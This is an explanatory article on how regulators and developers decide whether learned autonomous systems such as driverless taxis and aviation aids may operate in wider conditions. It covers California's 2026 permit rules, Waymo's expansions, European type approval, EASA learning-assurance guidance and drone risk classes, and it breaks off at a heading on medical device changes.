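# Expanding where learned autonomous systems may operate: certified evidence versus assumed safety

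## Operating domains and what it means to enlarge one

A learned autonomous system is a machine that does a job without a human operator and whose behaviour comes largely from training on data. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Such a system works only under stated conditions, which its developer usually wants to widen eventually. Suppose a driverless taxi has carried passengers for several years in dry, warm cities, and the company now plans to offer rides in a city with long, snowy winters. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, made a similar expansion when it opened its service in Denver in September 2026 (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). The hypothetical taxi has almost no record of driving on ice. Engineers, regulators and companies disagree about who should decide whether it may operate in the new city, and on what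 basis.

### The operating domain

A system's operational design domain, or operating domain, is the set of conditions engineers designed it for. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, quotes the usual definition, which covers weather and other environmental conditions, geography, time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The idea began in the car industry and has spread to aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies it to any system based on AI, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. A simple domain for the imaginary taxi fits in a small table, with the proposed change beside it.

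| Condition | Present domain | Proposed domain |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Central districts of three desert cities | The same, plus the centre of one northern city |
| Road type | City streets, no motorways | No change |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | Up to 45 mph, or 25 mph on snow |
| Weather | Dry or light rain | Dry, rain or light snow |
| Hours | All hours | All hours, except during a blizzard warning |

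An expansion is any change that widens a row in such a table or removes a restriction within it, such as adding a new city, a higher speed, or a first motorway in a city that the taxis already serve. Domains can also shrink for a few days. In November 2026, Waymo and the mayor of San Francisco announced that the company would pause rides in the Bay Area ahead of storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). In some places the boundary has legal force. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to name the domain and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it.

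The table has a single entry for "light snow", but Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes snow as a spectrum from a light dusting to a whiteout, with icy patches on the road and banks of snow beside it. The rows also depend on one another. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center distinguish the parameters and their ranges from the relations among them. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Experts can often write down the ranges, but the relations are much harder, and the team considers them almost impossible to define in advance when they involve something as complex as weather. A written domain is therefore always approximate and often incomplete.

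Their remedy is to derive the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition (a certain speed, temperature and visibility, say) becomes an anchor point. A bell-shaped function around each anchor gives any other condition x an affinity between 0 and 1, high close to the anchor and near 0 far away. The affinities combine as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)),

so that two anchors with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition lies inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold, which the engineers set from held-out data and from the share of valid conditions that they are willing to exclude by mistake. A domain of this sort extends about as far as recorded experience does. For the desert taxi, a snowy morning would be far from every anchor and so outside.

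### Why learning makes expansion hard

An engineer can often find a conventional machine's limits by reading its design. If a braking controller uses a formula that assumes a certain grip between tyre and road, the engineer knows that the formula fails on ice, and roughly how badly.

Engineers cannot read a trained neural network in the same way. Wiesbrock explains why with a toy system that sorts pictures of dogs and cats. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's many parameters until it classifies as many of the training pictures correctly as possible. Nobody knows what the individual parameters mean, so when the network mistakes a cat for a dog, no engineer can find and repair a faulty line of code. Training also optimises performance only on the examples in the training set. If that set held few snowy streets, the network may perform well or poorly in snow, and engineers cannot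 tell which by inspecting the parameters.

Competence may also drop without warning. A classifier of this kind outputs the candidate answer to which it assigns the highest probability, so it still returns an answer when slush covers the lane markings. Engineers can add a separate monitor to catch such cases, but the prospects of this working are mixed.

A learned system may still work where its training data were thin. Such systems are useful because they often handle scenes that were not in their training data, and Waymo describes its software as one system meant to work across diverse conditions. But the developer cannot determine how far this ability extends by inspecting the system, and so has to test it statistically. Wiesbrock points out that a single wrong answer does not show a learned system to be defective, since testers can always find some counterexample, and one error in 10,000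 cases may be acceptable. Testers therefore need many cases, and the mix of cases has to resemble the conditions where the system will operate.

### The same list with different frequencies

The need for a matching mix shows that "domain" is ambiguous. It can mean a list of permitted conditions, as in the table above, or a frequency distribution, which also includes how often each situation occurs.

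Wiesbrock's toy example, a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, shows how much measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany, where the customer wants to use the system, has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers covered every permitted type of animal and calculated correctly. They would have agreed if they had weighted their results by the real ratio.

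The same arithmetic applies to the taxi. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of its miles in each kind of condition, and r₁, r₂ and so on its crash rates in them. Its overall crash rate is then

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi has one crash per million miles on dry roads and ten per million on snow. In a city where 1% of its miles are on snow, its overall rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 crashes per million miles. In a city where 20% are on snow, the rate is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.8. The operating domain can list the same weather, speeds and road types for both cities, yet the taxi will crash more than two and a half times as often in the snowier one. A hard winter has a similar effect in a city the company already serves, even though nobody has decided to expand.

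Wiesbrock proposes including the frequencies in the description of the domain by dividing all situations into classes and giving each class its probability of occurring. The calculation becomes unreliable if the classes are too broad. If "snow" covers both powder and black ice, for example, the crash rate on "snow" will differ between cities. Wiesbrock therefore recommends splitting classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, but concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. In his group's experiments, though, even rough frequencies gave significantly better results than the common practice of testing combinations of conditions while ignoring how often they occur.

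Deriving a domain from data does not by itself show how often each condition will occur. In the method of Christensen and colleagues, engineers count how often each condition appeared, but the count does not affect the shape of the domain, so a condition recorded once extends it as much as one recorded a thousand times. Such a domain may be enough to decide whether a car can operate on a given morning, but estimating how many people the fleet will injure in a year also requires the frequency of each condition.

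### What "safe enough" means

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a technical sense of risk that combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often something goes wrong in the system, how long the system spends in situations where that could hurt someone, and the chance that someone or something averts the accident. Snow can worsen all three at once because sensors ice over, the car spends more time on slippery streets, and braking works less well.

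Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has taken every safety measure. A taxi with heated sensors and winter tyres may still hit a child who runs out from behind a snowbank. Nolte and colleagues argue that some residual risk is unavoidable because developers cannot foresee every situation in open traffic, and because a car cautious enough to avoid all harm would be of little use as transport.

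The usual standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that the residual risk is low enough to accept. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and the European Union's rules for driverless vehicles both call a risk unreasonable if it is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". A driverless taxi that sometimes crashes in snow would pass that test if it crashed less often than a careful human driver. California also forbids unreasonable risk but does not define it, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, also based on showing that there is no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

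An expansion makes the standard harder to apply. If the comparison covers all of a fleet's miles, millions of easy miles on dry roads can hide a poor record on snow. A fairer comparison for a new condition is with a careful human in that condition, who also slows down and crashes more often. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) allows for both comparisons, with limits on the risk in particular situations as well as limits for the whole fleet.

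To argue that a system meets the standard, developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", in the definition that Gyllenhammar and colleagues quote. The desert taxi's safety case might use crash records, track tests and simulations to argue that the car is safe enough on city streets in dry weather. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* describes the domain as a way to keep a safety case manageable, since the developer need argue only that the system is safe inside the domain and that it will not leave. Because the argument is specific to that environment, widening the domain adds conditions that it does not cover. Gyllenhammar and colleagues therefore want developers to re-examine their models after every change of domain, including the models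 of how often the car will meet each hazard.

The January 2026 draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. For example, a taxi whose cameras have iced over might turn into a side street, park and wait for help.

### Who decides, and on what basis

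Arguments about expansion often conflate who makes the decision with what the decision is based on. The decision may be made by a public authority with the power to refuse or by the developer itself.

Legal systems differ mostly in who decides whether an automated vehicle may operate. In Europe the vehicle needs type approval, in which an authority approves the design before sale, or at least an operating permit from an individual state. Nolte and colleagues describe the United States as relying on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product complies with the rules and the authority checks afterwards. Individual American states can add permits, and in California a developer that wants to change its operating domain must submit an updated safety case and test miles from the intended domain.

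A decision to enlarge an operating domain can rest on evidence from the new conditions or on an assumption. Assumed safety is the belief that a system will be safe in new conditions because it is generally capable or has done well elsewhere. Evidence from the new conditions becomes certified evidence when someone with the authority to refuse the enlargement has examined and accepted it. Waymo writes that "the same Waymo Driver navigating foggy San Francisco can navigate snowy Denver", which taken alone is an inference from general ability. On the same page, it also reports evidence from the new conditions, tens of thousands of miles driven in snow.

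| | Evidence from the new conditions | Assumption from general ability or past record |
|---|---|---|
| **An authority decides** | Official approval | No established position |
| **The developer decides** | Developer's evidence | Expand first |

Supporters of official approval hold that a developer should widen the domain only after an authority has accepted evidence from the new conditions. Supporters of the developer's-evidence position want the company to gather the same kind of evidence but decide for itself when it has enough. Those who would expand first let the system into the new conditions because of its general ability or past record, then watch what happens and correct the errors. Hardly anyone defends the remaining combination, official approval without evidence from the new conditions, though an authority could end up granting it by relying on a company's reputation.

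Evidence and assumption are also harder to separate than a table can show. California requires makers of heavy driverless trucks to test for 250,000 miles before they change an operating domain, but lets them drive up to 200,000 of those miles in other jurisdictions. Those outside miles are evidence about California only to the extent that the roads are similar.

Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much test miles can prove, whether evidence from old conditions applies to new ones, whether a system can detect that it has left its domain, and whether its operators can contain the damage if the expansion was a mistake. Someone who is confident about containment, for instance, has less reason to insist on proof of safety before expanding.

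You cannot tell from a country's law which position its companies hold, because a developer may be stricter than the law requires. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) describes the limits of Waymo's service area there as "self-imposed". Where the law leaves the decision to developers, one company may test through two winters before it carries passengers in snow, while a competitor may carry them in the first snowfall with no snow data, and both comply with the law.

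## The case for official approval before each expansion

The demand for official approval starts from the fact that the developer receives most of the benefit of an early expansion, while strangers bear much of the risk. When a company brings driverless taxis to a snowy city for the first time, it collects the fares, and by arriving first it may win customers who would otherwise go to a rival. The passengers have chosen the ride, but a cyclist in the next lane is exposed to the risk without having agreed to it.

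Liability law gives companies a reason to prevent injuries, because they expect to pay for them. The rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also require manufacturers to prove that they can pay damages. But courts act after the injury, and a company that is about to lose a market may accept a risk that people on the street would refuse.

The harm may also come before any warning. Serious crashes are rare, so a fleet with a dangerous weakness on ice could drive for weeks before anyone noticed. Every car in the fleet would have that weakness because they all run the same software, whereas a human driver who misjudges ice endangers the people around one car.

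Competition also raises the chance that at least one company will expand too early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies are considering entering the snowy city, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is ready. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one enters too early is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If an authority must approve each entry and misses one in five of these mistakes, each company's chance of entering too early falls to 2%, and the chance that at least one does so falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. This improvement depends on the authority reaching its own view. An official who trusts the company's account will miss whatever the company missed, and the chance will rise back towards 41%.

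### California's rules of April 2026

California's present rules date from 28 April 2026, with some parts taking effect later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer that already has a permit for public service may not introduce any of seven changes until the DMV approves an amended application. In the examples below, the desert taxi hypothetically operates in California.

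| Change that needs an amended permit | Example |
|---|---|
| Different level of automation | A car that needed a person ready to take over no longer does |
| New type of road | The taxi's first motorway |
| Top speed more than 15 mph above the permit's | From 45 to 65 mph |
| New area | The centre of the northern city |
| Removal of a restricted condition | Light snow |
| New make or model of vehicle | A van in place of a saloon car |
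| Different days or hours | Night rides under a daytime permit |

The 15 mph margin is measured from the speed on the permit, so a company cannot reach 75 mph through a series of small increases without approval. The list does allow an increase from 45 to 60 mph, though a car needs nearly 80% more distance to brake at 60 mph than at 45.

All seven items concern which conditions the domain permits, not how often the cars meet them, so a company could send ten times as many taxis into the foggiest part of its area without applying again. The list also omits new driving software, although retraining a network can change how the cars behave on streets where they already have permission to drive. The department proposed an eighth item but dropped it because, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the item could delay useful changes, such as a quick software update that helps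 first responders switch off the driving system.

To amend its permit, the manufacturer must pay $3,275 and describe an updated safety case, with data from road tests or simulation. The case must cover functional safety (what happens when a part fails), the safety of the intended function (what happens when every part works but the system still misjudges the scene), AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operations. The safety of the intended function probably matters most for an expansion, since a car with no faults can still misclassify a snowbank as open road. The manufacturer must also list the weather and other conditions its cars cannot handle and describe how the cars respond to them. It must notify the local authorities in writing but does not need their consent.

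The rule also requires at least 25,000 test miles for ordinary cars on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish in 25 days, and the total is far too small to measure a rate of serious injuries. The rule also sets no minimum for the new part of the domain. A company that wants to add light snow must test throughout the domain, but no specific number of miles has to be on snow. The rule for a heavy truck's first permit is stricter because it requires testing in all the conditions in which the truck will operate.

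A first permit for an ordinary car requires 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. The California DMV requires less for an expansion because, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), "the amendment builds upon the original application". The same reduction applies whether a company is adding a suburb with the same streets and weather or operating in winter for the first time. It is reasonable for the suburb but harder to justify for winter, because it then relies on the company's record in other conditions, which is the kind of inference the approval process should test.

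A heavy truck's maker needs 250,000 miles for an expansion, and at least 50,000 of them must be driverless miles within the intended domain in California. For the rest, the department accepts miles driven outside California in a domain that is either the same, meaning identical in road type, speeds, weather and traffic, or "comparable", meaning similar enough in roads, speeds, climate, signs and markings to demonstrate safety in California. Department staff judge each claim that a domain is comparable. Miles in ordinary cars count only if they are driven under a California testing permit, so miles driven in Michigan snow would not count toward the 25,000 that those cars need.

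The department approves the application if the manufacturer has submitted everything and has done the testing "necessary to satisfy the department" that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Covington reads the rules as giving the department wide discretion. If the department refuses, the manufacturer can demand a hearing. Officials have 30 business days to tell an applicant whether its file is complete, and another 30 to point out deficiencies. The department also cannot approve a driverless vehicle until 30 days after a public notice. Covington therefore warns manufacturers to allow time for regulatory review when they plan a change.

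### An authority that reads the applicant's own file

Much of what the department reviews consists of the manufacturer's own assurances. The applicant promises that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain. It certifies that they are designed to obey traffic law, that they meet industry standards against cyber-attack, and that it has tested them and "is satisfied" that they are safe. Someone at the company signs the plans and reports under penalty of perjury, which discourages fraud but does not prevent honest mistakes. The department decides whether the manufacturer's tests are enough, but does no driving tests of its own under these rules.

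The department does not necessarily see all the evidence. An earlier draft of the rules would have required a completed safety case with the evidence. After comments on the draft, the department required only a description of how the evidence supports the case, because the full material "may be highly technical and voluminous". It also dropped a plan to make manufacturers report material changes to the safety case within ten business days, so between applications it learns of such changes only if it asks.

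Reviewers may also lack the expertise to judge applications. The department acknowledges that no single safety standard covers automated driving, and it lets manufacturers choose their methods as long as they explain them. Two applicants may therefore argue for safety in quite different ways, and judging each argument on its merits takes more skill than comparing a car with a checklist. The rules allow but do not require the department to consult outside experts, who are bound to secrecy by contract.

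These weaknesses reduce the value of the second judgement. If a reviewer who sees only a description misses half of the companies' mistakes instead of one in five, the chance of at least one premature entry in the example above is about 23%, still well below 41%. The department can also demand more information and refuse a permit, and Covington expects it to evaluate the substance of the safety cases. A developer that knows officials may ask for the underlying data has a reason to examine the data more carefully before it applies. California's approval is therefore more than self-certification, though officials may accept a description of the evidence instead of the evidence itself.

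### Waymo's larger California domain

Waymo's latest expansion in California began under the earlier version of these rules. On 21 November 2025, the Department of Motor Vehicles approved an area covering the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. CBS News reported that the company's permit had previously covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San José in the north, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south. The department also approved a new vehicle, the Ojai.

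The expansion changed two of the seven items in the domain, area and vehicle model, and left the others as they were. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* lists all road types, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road.

Waymo needed approval from both the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) before it could charge for driverless rides in the new area. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the CPUC's decision letter, sets out how the two divide the work. The DMV decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. It checks that the application is complete and must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The CPUC regulates paid passenger transport and leaves the assessment of the driving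 to the DMV. CPUC staff review a passenger safety plan covering matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach a person during the trip, how the company responds to a hostile person outside, and whether disabled passengers can use all of this.

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) described a button that honks the car's horn to help a rider find it, a way for support staff to send a replacement when a trip breaks down, and a team that prepares for emergencies. The request drew 29 supportive responses and two protests, both from San Diego. The city's Metropolitan Transit System feared that stalled taxis would block its buses and trolley tracks, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted local communities to have a say in whether the service came. Its taxicab committee feared that drivers would lose their jobs.

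Waymo (2026) answered that these were policy objections, which the commission's procedure does not allow. The commission's staff agreed, writing that the department was responsible for safe operation on the road and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. As a result, neither authority addressed the transit agency's concern about its tracks. The outage happened a month after the department's approval, so the department could not have considered it in that decision, and the commission's staff did not accept it as grounds for protest.

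On 1 May 2026, the staff asked Waymo for more information about preventing children from riding alone and protecting riders during large disruptions. Two weeks later, Waymo described its age checks, its methods of detecting a lone child in the car, and its arrangements for response teams and messages to riders. On 14 August, the staff found the reply sufficient and approved the expansion as requested.

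The commission had handled the two previous expansions much faster.

| Area added | Department's approval | Request to commission | Commission staff's approval | Days from request to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
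| Rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, most of Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

Protests alone do not explain the difference. The 2025 request had none (CPUC, 2025), but the 2024 request had several and still took only six weeks. In 2026, the commission's staff suspended the request until 27 June for further review (CPUC, *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*), then extended the suspension to 25 September (Electrek, *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties*, 2026). Of the 266 days between the two approvals, Waymo used 68 before filing and 14 to answer the staff's questions. The request was with the commission for the other 184.

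The delay of nearly nine months led to fuller written procedures for lone children and stranded passengers, but to no new evidence about how the cars drive in Sacramento or San Diego, because the commission's review does not cover driving. An argument for official approval on the grounds of safe driving therefore has to rely on the department's decision of November 2025, which the later delay neither strengthens nor weakens.

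Mothers Against Drunk Driving was among the supporters of the expansion, and many respondents argued that it could reduce collisions. Waymo cites data showing that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks in the places where it already operates. If the same is true in the new cities, waiting for approval led to injuries that could have been avoided.

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows when a review is worth the delay. Suppose one expansion in ten would put a system on the road that is worse than human drivers in the new conditions, and that this system would injure 20 more people than human drivers would before anyone stopped it. A review that catches half of these systems prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 injury per application on average. Suppose each of the other nine expansions would prevent one injury a month. Each month of review then allows an average of 0.9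 injuries per application that the expansion would have prevented, so the review prevents more injuries than it allows only if it takes less than about five weeks. If a bad system would injure 200 more people instead of 20, a review of eleven months would still be worthwhile.

The objection that approval is slow is therefore stronger the longer the review takes and the less likely it is to find a dangerous flaw. The objection also rests on the assumption that the system is probably safer than human drivers in the new conditions, which the review is supposed to establish. Waymo's case for its new cities was better than most on this point, since the permitted roads, speeds and weather were already in its operating domain. A request to add snow would have less of a track record to support it.

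The approval also covered 18 counties at once and left most of the pace to Waymo, which decides, after its own validation, when the first driverless taxi appears in Anaheim or Santa Rosa. Waymo announced that the rollout would be "gradual and guided by our safety framework". The company still had to build depots and charging stations, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*. A strict reading of "approval before each expansion" would require a separate decision for each city. That is hardly practical at the 2026 pace of nine months per review, because 18 consecutive reviews would take thirteen and a half years.

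### Approval in Europe and Britain

Under European type approval, people outside the company do more of the checking. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, requires the maker to declare the operating domain, including its weather limits, and the approval applies to that domain. A national authority, usually with a specialist testing organisation, examines the safety argument, audits how the company manages safety, and has the vehicle tested. This partly answers the objection that officials read only what the applicant has written, although the maker still supplies most of the data.

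To add light snow, the maker of the desert taxi would have to report the change to the authority that approved the system, which would then decide whether to extend the approval and what further tests to require. Even an approval that included snow would not allow the taxi to operate in Helsinki, because member states keep the power to regulate traffic and local transport services. In Europe, the vehicle's approval thus tends to cover the weather and speeds the system can cope with, while national or local authorities decide where it may work. California's department handles both in one application.

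UN Regulation 157 shows an expansion made in the rule itself. It covers systems that drive a car on motorway-like roads while the person at the wheel stays ready to take over. The first version, from 2020, limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in a single step. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about 4.7 times as much distance to brake from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h. Each maker still had to obtain approval for its own system before using the higher limit.

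A common ceiling protects the public from the most optimistic maker, but it also holds back a maker with good evidence until governments agree to change the rule for everyone. The UN's June 2026 regulation for driverless systems relies less on such ceilings. Each maker argues for the safety of its own system, so the domain can be as wide as the maker's evidence supports. Under the UN's type-approval system, a maker that modifies an approved type has to notify the authority, which decides whether the existing approval can be extended to the new version. Like California's reviewers, the authority has to make the difficult judgement of whether an argument about the old domain still holds in the larger one.

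Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes the domain part of the permission. The government authorises a vehicle to drive itself in particular locations and circumstances if it is at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company needs a change to the authorisation to operate beyond them. A service that resembles a taxi can also run under a special permit if the local licensing authority consents. San Diego's transit agency wanted a similar local say, but California's commission had rejected the idea in an earlier decision, saying it would give each city a veto and produce a patchwork of local rules.

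## How aviation and medicine approve new uses of learned systems

Makers of aircraft and of riskier medical devices have needed official approval before sale for decades, and both industries are now adding learned systems to their products. European aviation guidance details the evidence an authority should see before a learned component operates in a given set of conditions. American medical regulators can also approve a maker's procedure for changing a device, which lets the maker carry out those changes without a new application.

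### What European aviation guidance asks for

Aviation engineers normally show that software is safe by writing requirements and checking that every part of the program meets them. They cannot check a trained network's parameters in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposes "learning assurance" in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). The applicant has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the finished model performs well enough on new inputs.

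The applicant first defines the operating domain at two levels. The whole system's domain covers conditions such as altitude and weather. The learned component's domain must be more detailed and include properties of its inputs, because an image can be too dark for a network even in weather the system permits. The applicant then collects data across the component's domain and checks that they are complete and representative. It commits to a numerical limit on how much worse the model will do on new data than on its training data, and checks that limit with a test set kept out of training. Once the system is in service, someone has to monitor whether the component's inputs still match its domain, and the crew must learn of unsafe conditions in time to act.

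The amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could cause and how much authority the system has. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system can act by itself while a person oversees it. A Level 3 system acts with remote supervision or none, as a driverless taxi does. The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends it to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

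None of this guidance is binding. EASA made its first formal proposal in November 2025 and presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular branches of aviation. Until then, authorities can set special conditions for individual projects.

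The industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a joint committee formed in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comment in August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the expected publication date. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish companion documents by mid-2027 on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

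*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance offers little help in turning assumptions about the whole system's domain into evidence about the network. A more serious gap for expansion concerns changes to an approved design. European aviation law separates major changes, which EASA must approve, from minor ones, which a maker with the right authorisation can approve itself. EASA acknowledges that it may need new guidance on classifying changes to learned components. Until it has that guidance, a maker that retrains a network for a new kind of runway cannot be sure whether the change is major or minor.

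EASA is more explicit than California about what officials need to see. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that they ask early what expertise, audit access and test evidence they need, what they can review directly, what may need independent assessment, and what the system should not be used for.

### A landing aid that finds runways by camera

EASA illustrates its guidance with a landing aid developed by the company Daedalean. EASA and Daedalean report that they studied the use of neural networks in aircraft in two joint projects, the second from July 2020 to May 2021. The landing aid uses a camera on the nose of a small aircraft to photograph the ground ahead. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in each image, and conventional software uses them to calculate how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The pilot sees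 the result on a display and continues to fly the aircraft.

The system's domain is daytime flight in good visibility towards hard-surfaced runways. The applicant describes it by altitude, approach angle, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, and adds brightness and contrast for the network. If engineers divided each of these eight conditions into five bands, they would get 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, and most would contain no images unless the engineers collected them deliberately.

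How the developers divide their data matters as much as the quantity. If the same runway appeared in both training and test images, the network could score well by recognising that runway. Daedalean therefore splits the data by runway and by landing, so that some test runways are new to the network. A separate group prepares the test set, and nobody marks the runway corners in it until the test phase. Engineers also examine which parts of an image most influenced the output, which can reveal that the network relies on a building beside the runway instead of the runway.

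Suppose the maker now wants to add night landings. The table shows the same steps for that change and for the desert taxi's first encounter with snow.

| Step | Landing aid at night | Taxi in light snow |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine the domain | Hours of darkness, runway lighting, camera noise | Snow depth, road grip, sensor icing |
| Collect data across it | Night approaches at many heights and distances | Snowy trips on many kinds of street |
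| Keep test cases separate | Runways absent from the training data | Districts and storms absent from the training data |
| Respond to unfamiliar inputs | Switch off the guidance | Stop somewhere safe |

The driverless taxi is at the greatest disadvantage in the last row, because it has nobody on board to judge beforehand whether conditions are suitable or to take over. When the landing aid receives an unfamiliar image or its own estimate is too uncertain, it disables its output and the pilot lands by sight. Boeing's experimental system for driving an aircraft around an airport, another of EASA's examples, controls the aircraft itself, but its pilots decide beforehand whether conditions are suitable and can take over at any moment.

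The landing aid shows how the guidance would work, but it is not an approval. Its test flights used uncertified computer hardware, and the project reports did not set out all the requirements for a real assessment. A wrong reading could contribute to a failure in aviation's "hazardous" category, one step below "catastrophic". If the aid were connected to an autopilot, the maker would have to consider even worse failures and probably meet the requirements of a higher level. Giving a system more authority can therefore require new evidence even when the runways and weather stay the same.

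### Operating domains drawn from flight data

Road engineers tend to build an operating domain from scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing at night in rain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with an approach for aviation that starts from the data the component will receive. The anchor-point method of Christensen and colleagues goes further and calculates the domain's boundary from recorded data.

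The team tested the method on preliminary versions of a system that warns pilots of collisions with other aircraft. The system's correct domain was already known, so they could compare the calculated domain with it. They used 622,110 recorded states for the part of the system that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal part, then tried a million other combinations of conditions on each. More than 99% of the combinations that the method accepted belonged to the known domain. But with the threshold set to exclude about 10% of valid recorded states, the method rejected about 41% of the valid combinations in the vertical test and 54% in the horizontal one, because the recordings contained no states from large parts of the known domain.

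In a second test, the team removed a whole region of the vertical data and checked whether the method would wrongly include it. A common simple approach is to draw a convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents, around the remaining points. This wrongly accepted 55% of test points from the missing region. The anchor-point method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it received examples marked as outside the domain. A regulator would usually prefer a method that errs toward too small a domain, which loses the operator business, over one that errs toward too large a domain, which exposes people to untested conditions.

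However, the method shows where data are dense, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that operation there may still be unsafe. If a company drove the desert taxi through two winters with a safety driver who repeatedly had to take over, those trips would add snow to the domain even though the taxi had performed badly. An authority could use the calculated boundary to find conditions with no data, but would need separate evidence of how well the system performed inside that boundary.

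### Matching the evidence to the people at risk

Drone regulators require more evidence when a failure could hurt more people. Europe uses the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method from an international group of aviation authorities. The European rules, as revised in June 2026, include version 2.5 of the method, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules for unmanned aircraft* (2026).

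The operator first finds a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people living or working below. As a rule, ten times as many people per square kilometre raises the class by one. An air risk class, from a to d, reflects how likely the drone is to meet crewed aircraft. Measures such as a parachute or a different route can lower these classes. The two classes together determine one of six assurance levels, which sets how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives. At a low level, the operator can often declare that it complies. Higher levels require supporting evidence, and the most demanding objectives require an outside body to check it.

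A drone three metres across is in ground risk class 4 when it inspects power lines over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. Over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone is in class 6. If the air risk is class b in both places and the operator adds no protective measures, the required assurance level rises from III to V. At level V, European rules also require a type certificate for the drone.

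California's minimum of 25,000 test miles, by contrast, does not depend on how many people the taxis would put at risk. A sliding scale for taxis could use speed and the number of pedestrians and cyclists. The drone classes mostly measure how many people are exposed, though, and are a poor guide to how likely a learned system is to fail in new weather. Snow on familiar streets would not change a taxi's equivalent class, so a road version would need a separate test for conditions that are new to the software, just as the drone method covers weather through separate safety objectives.

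### Approving medical changes in advance

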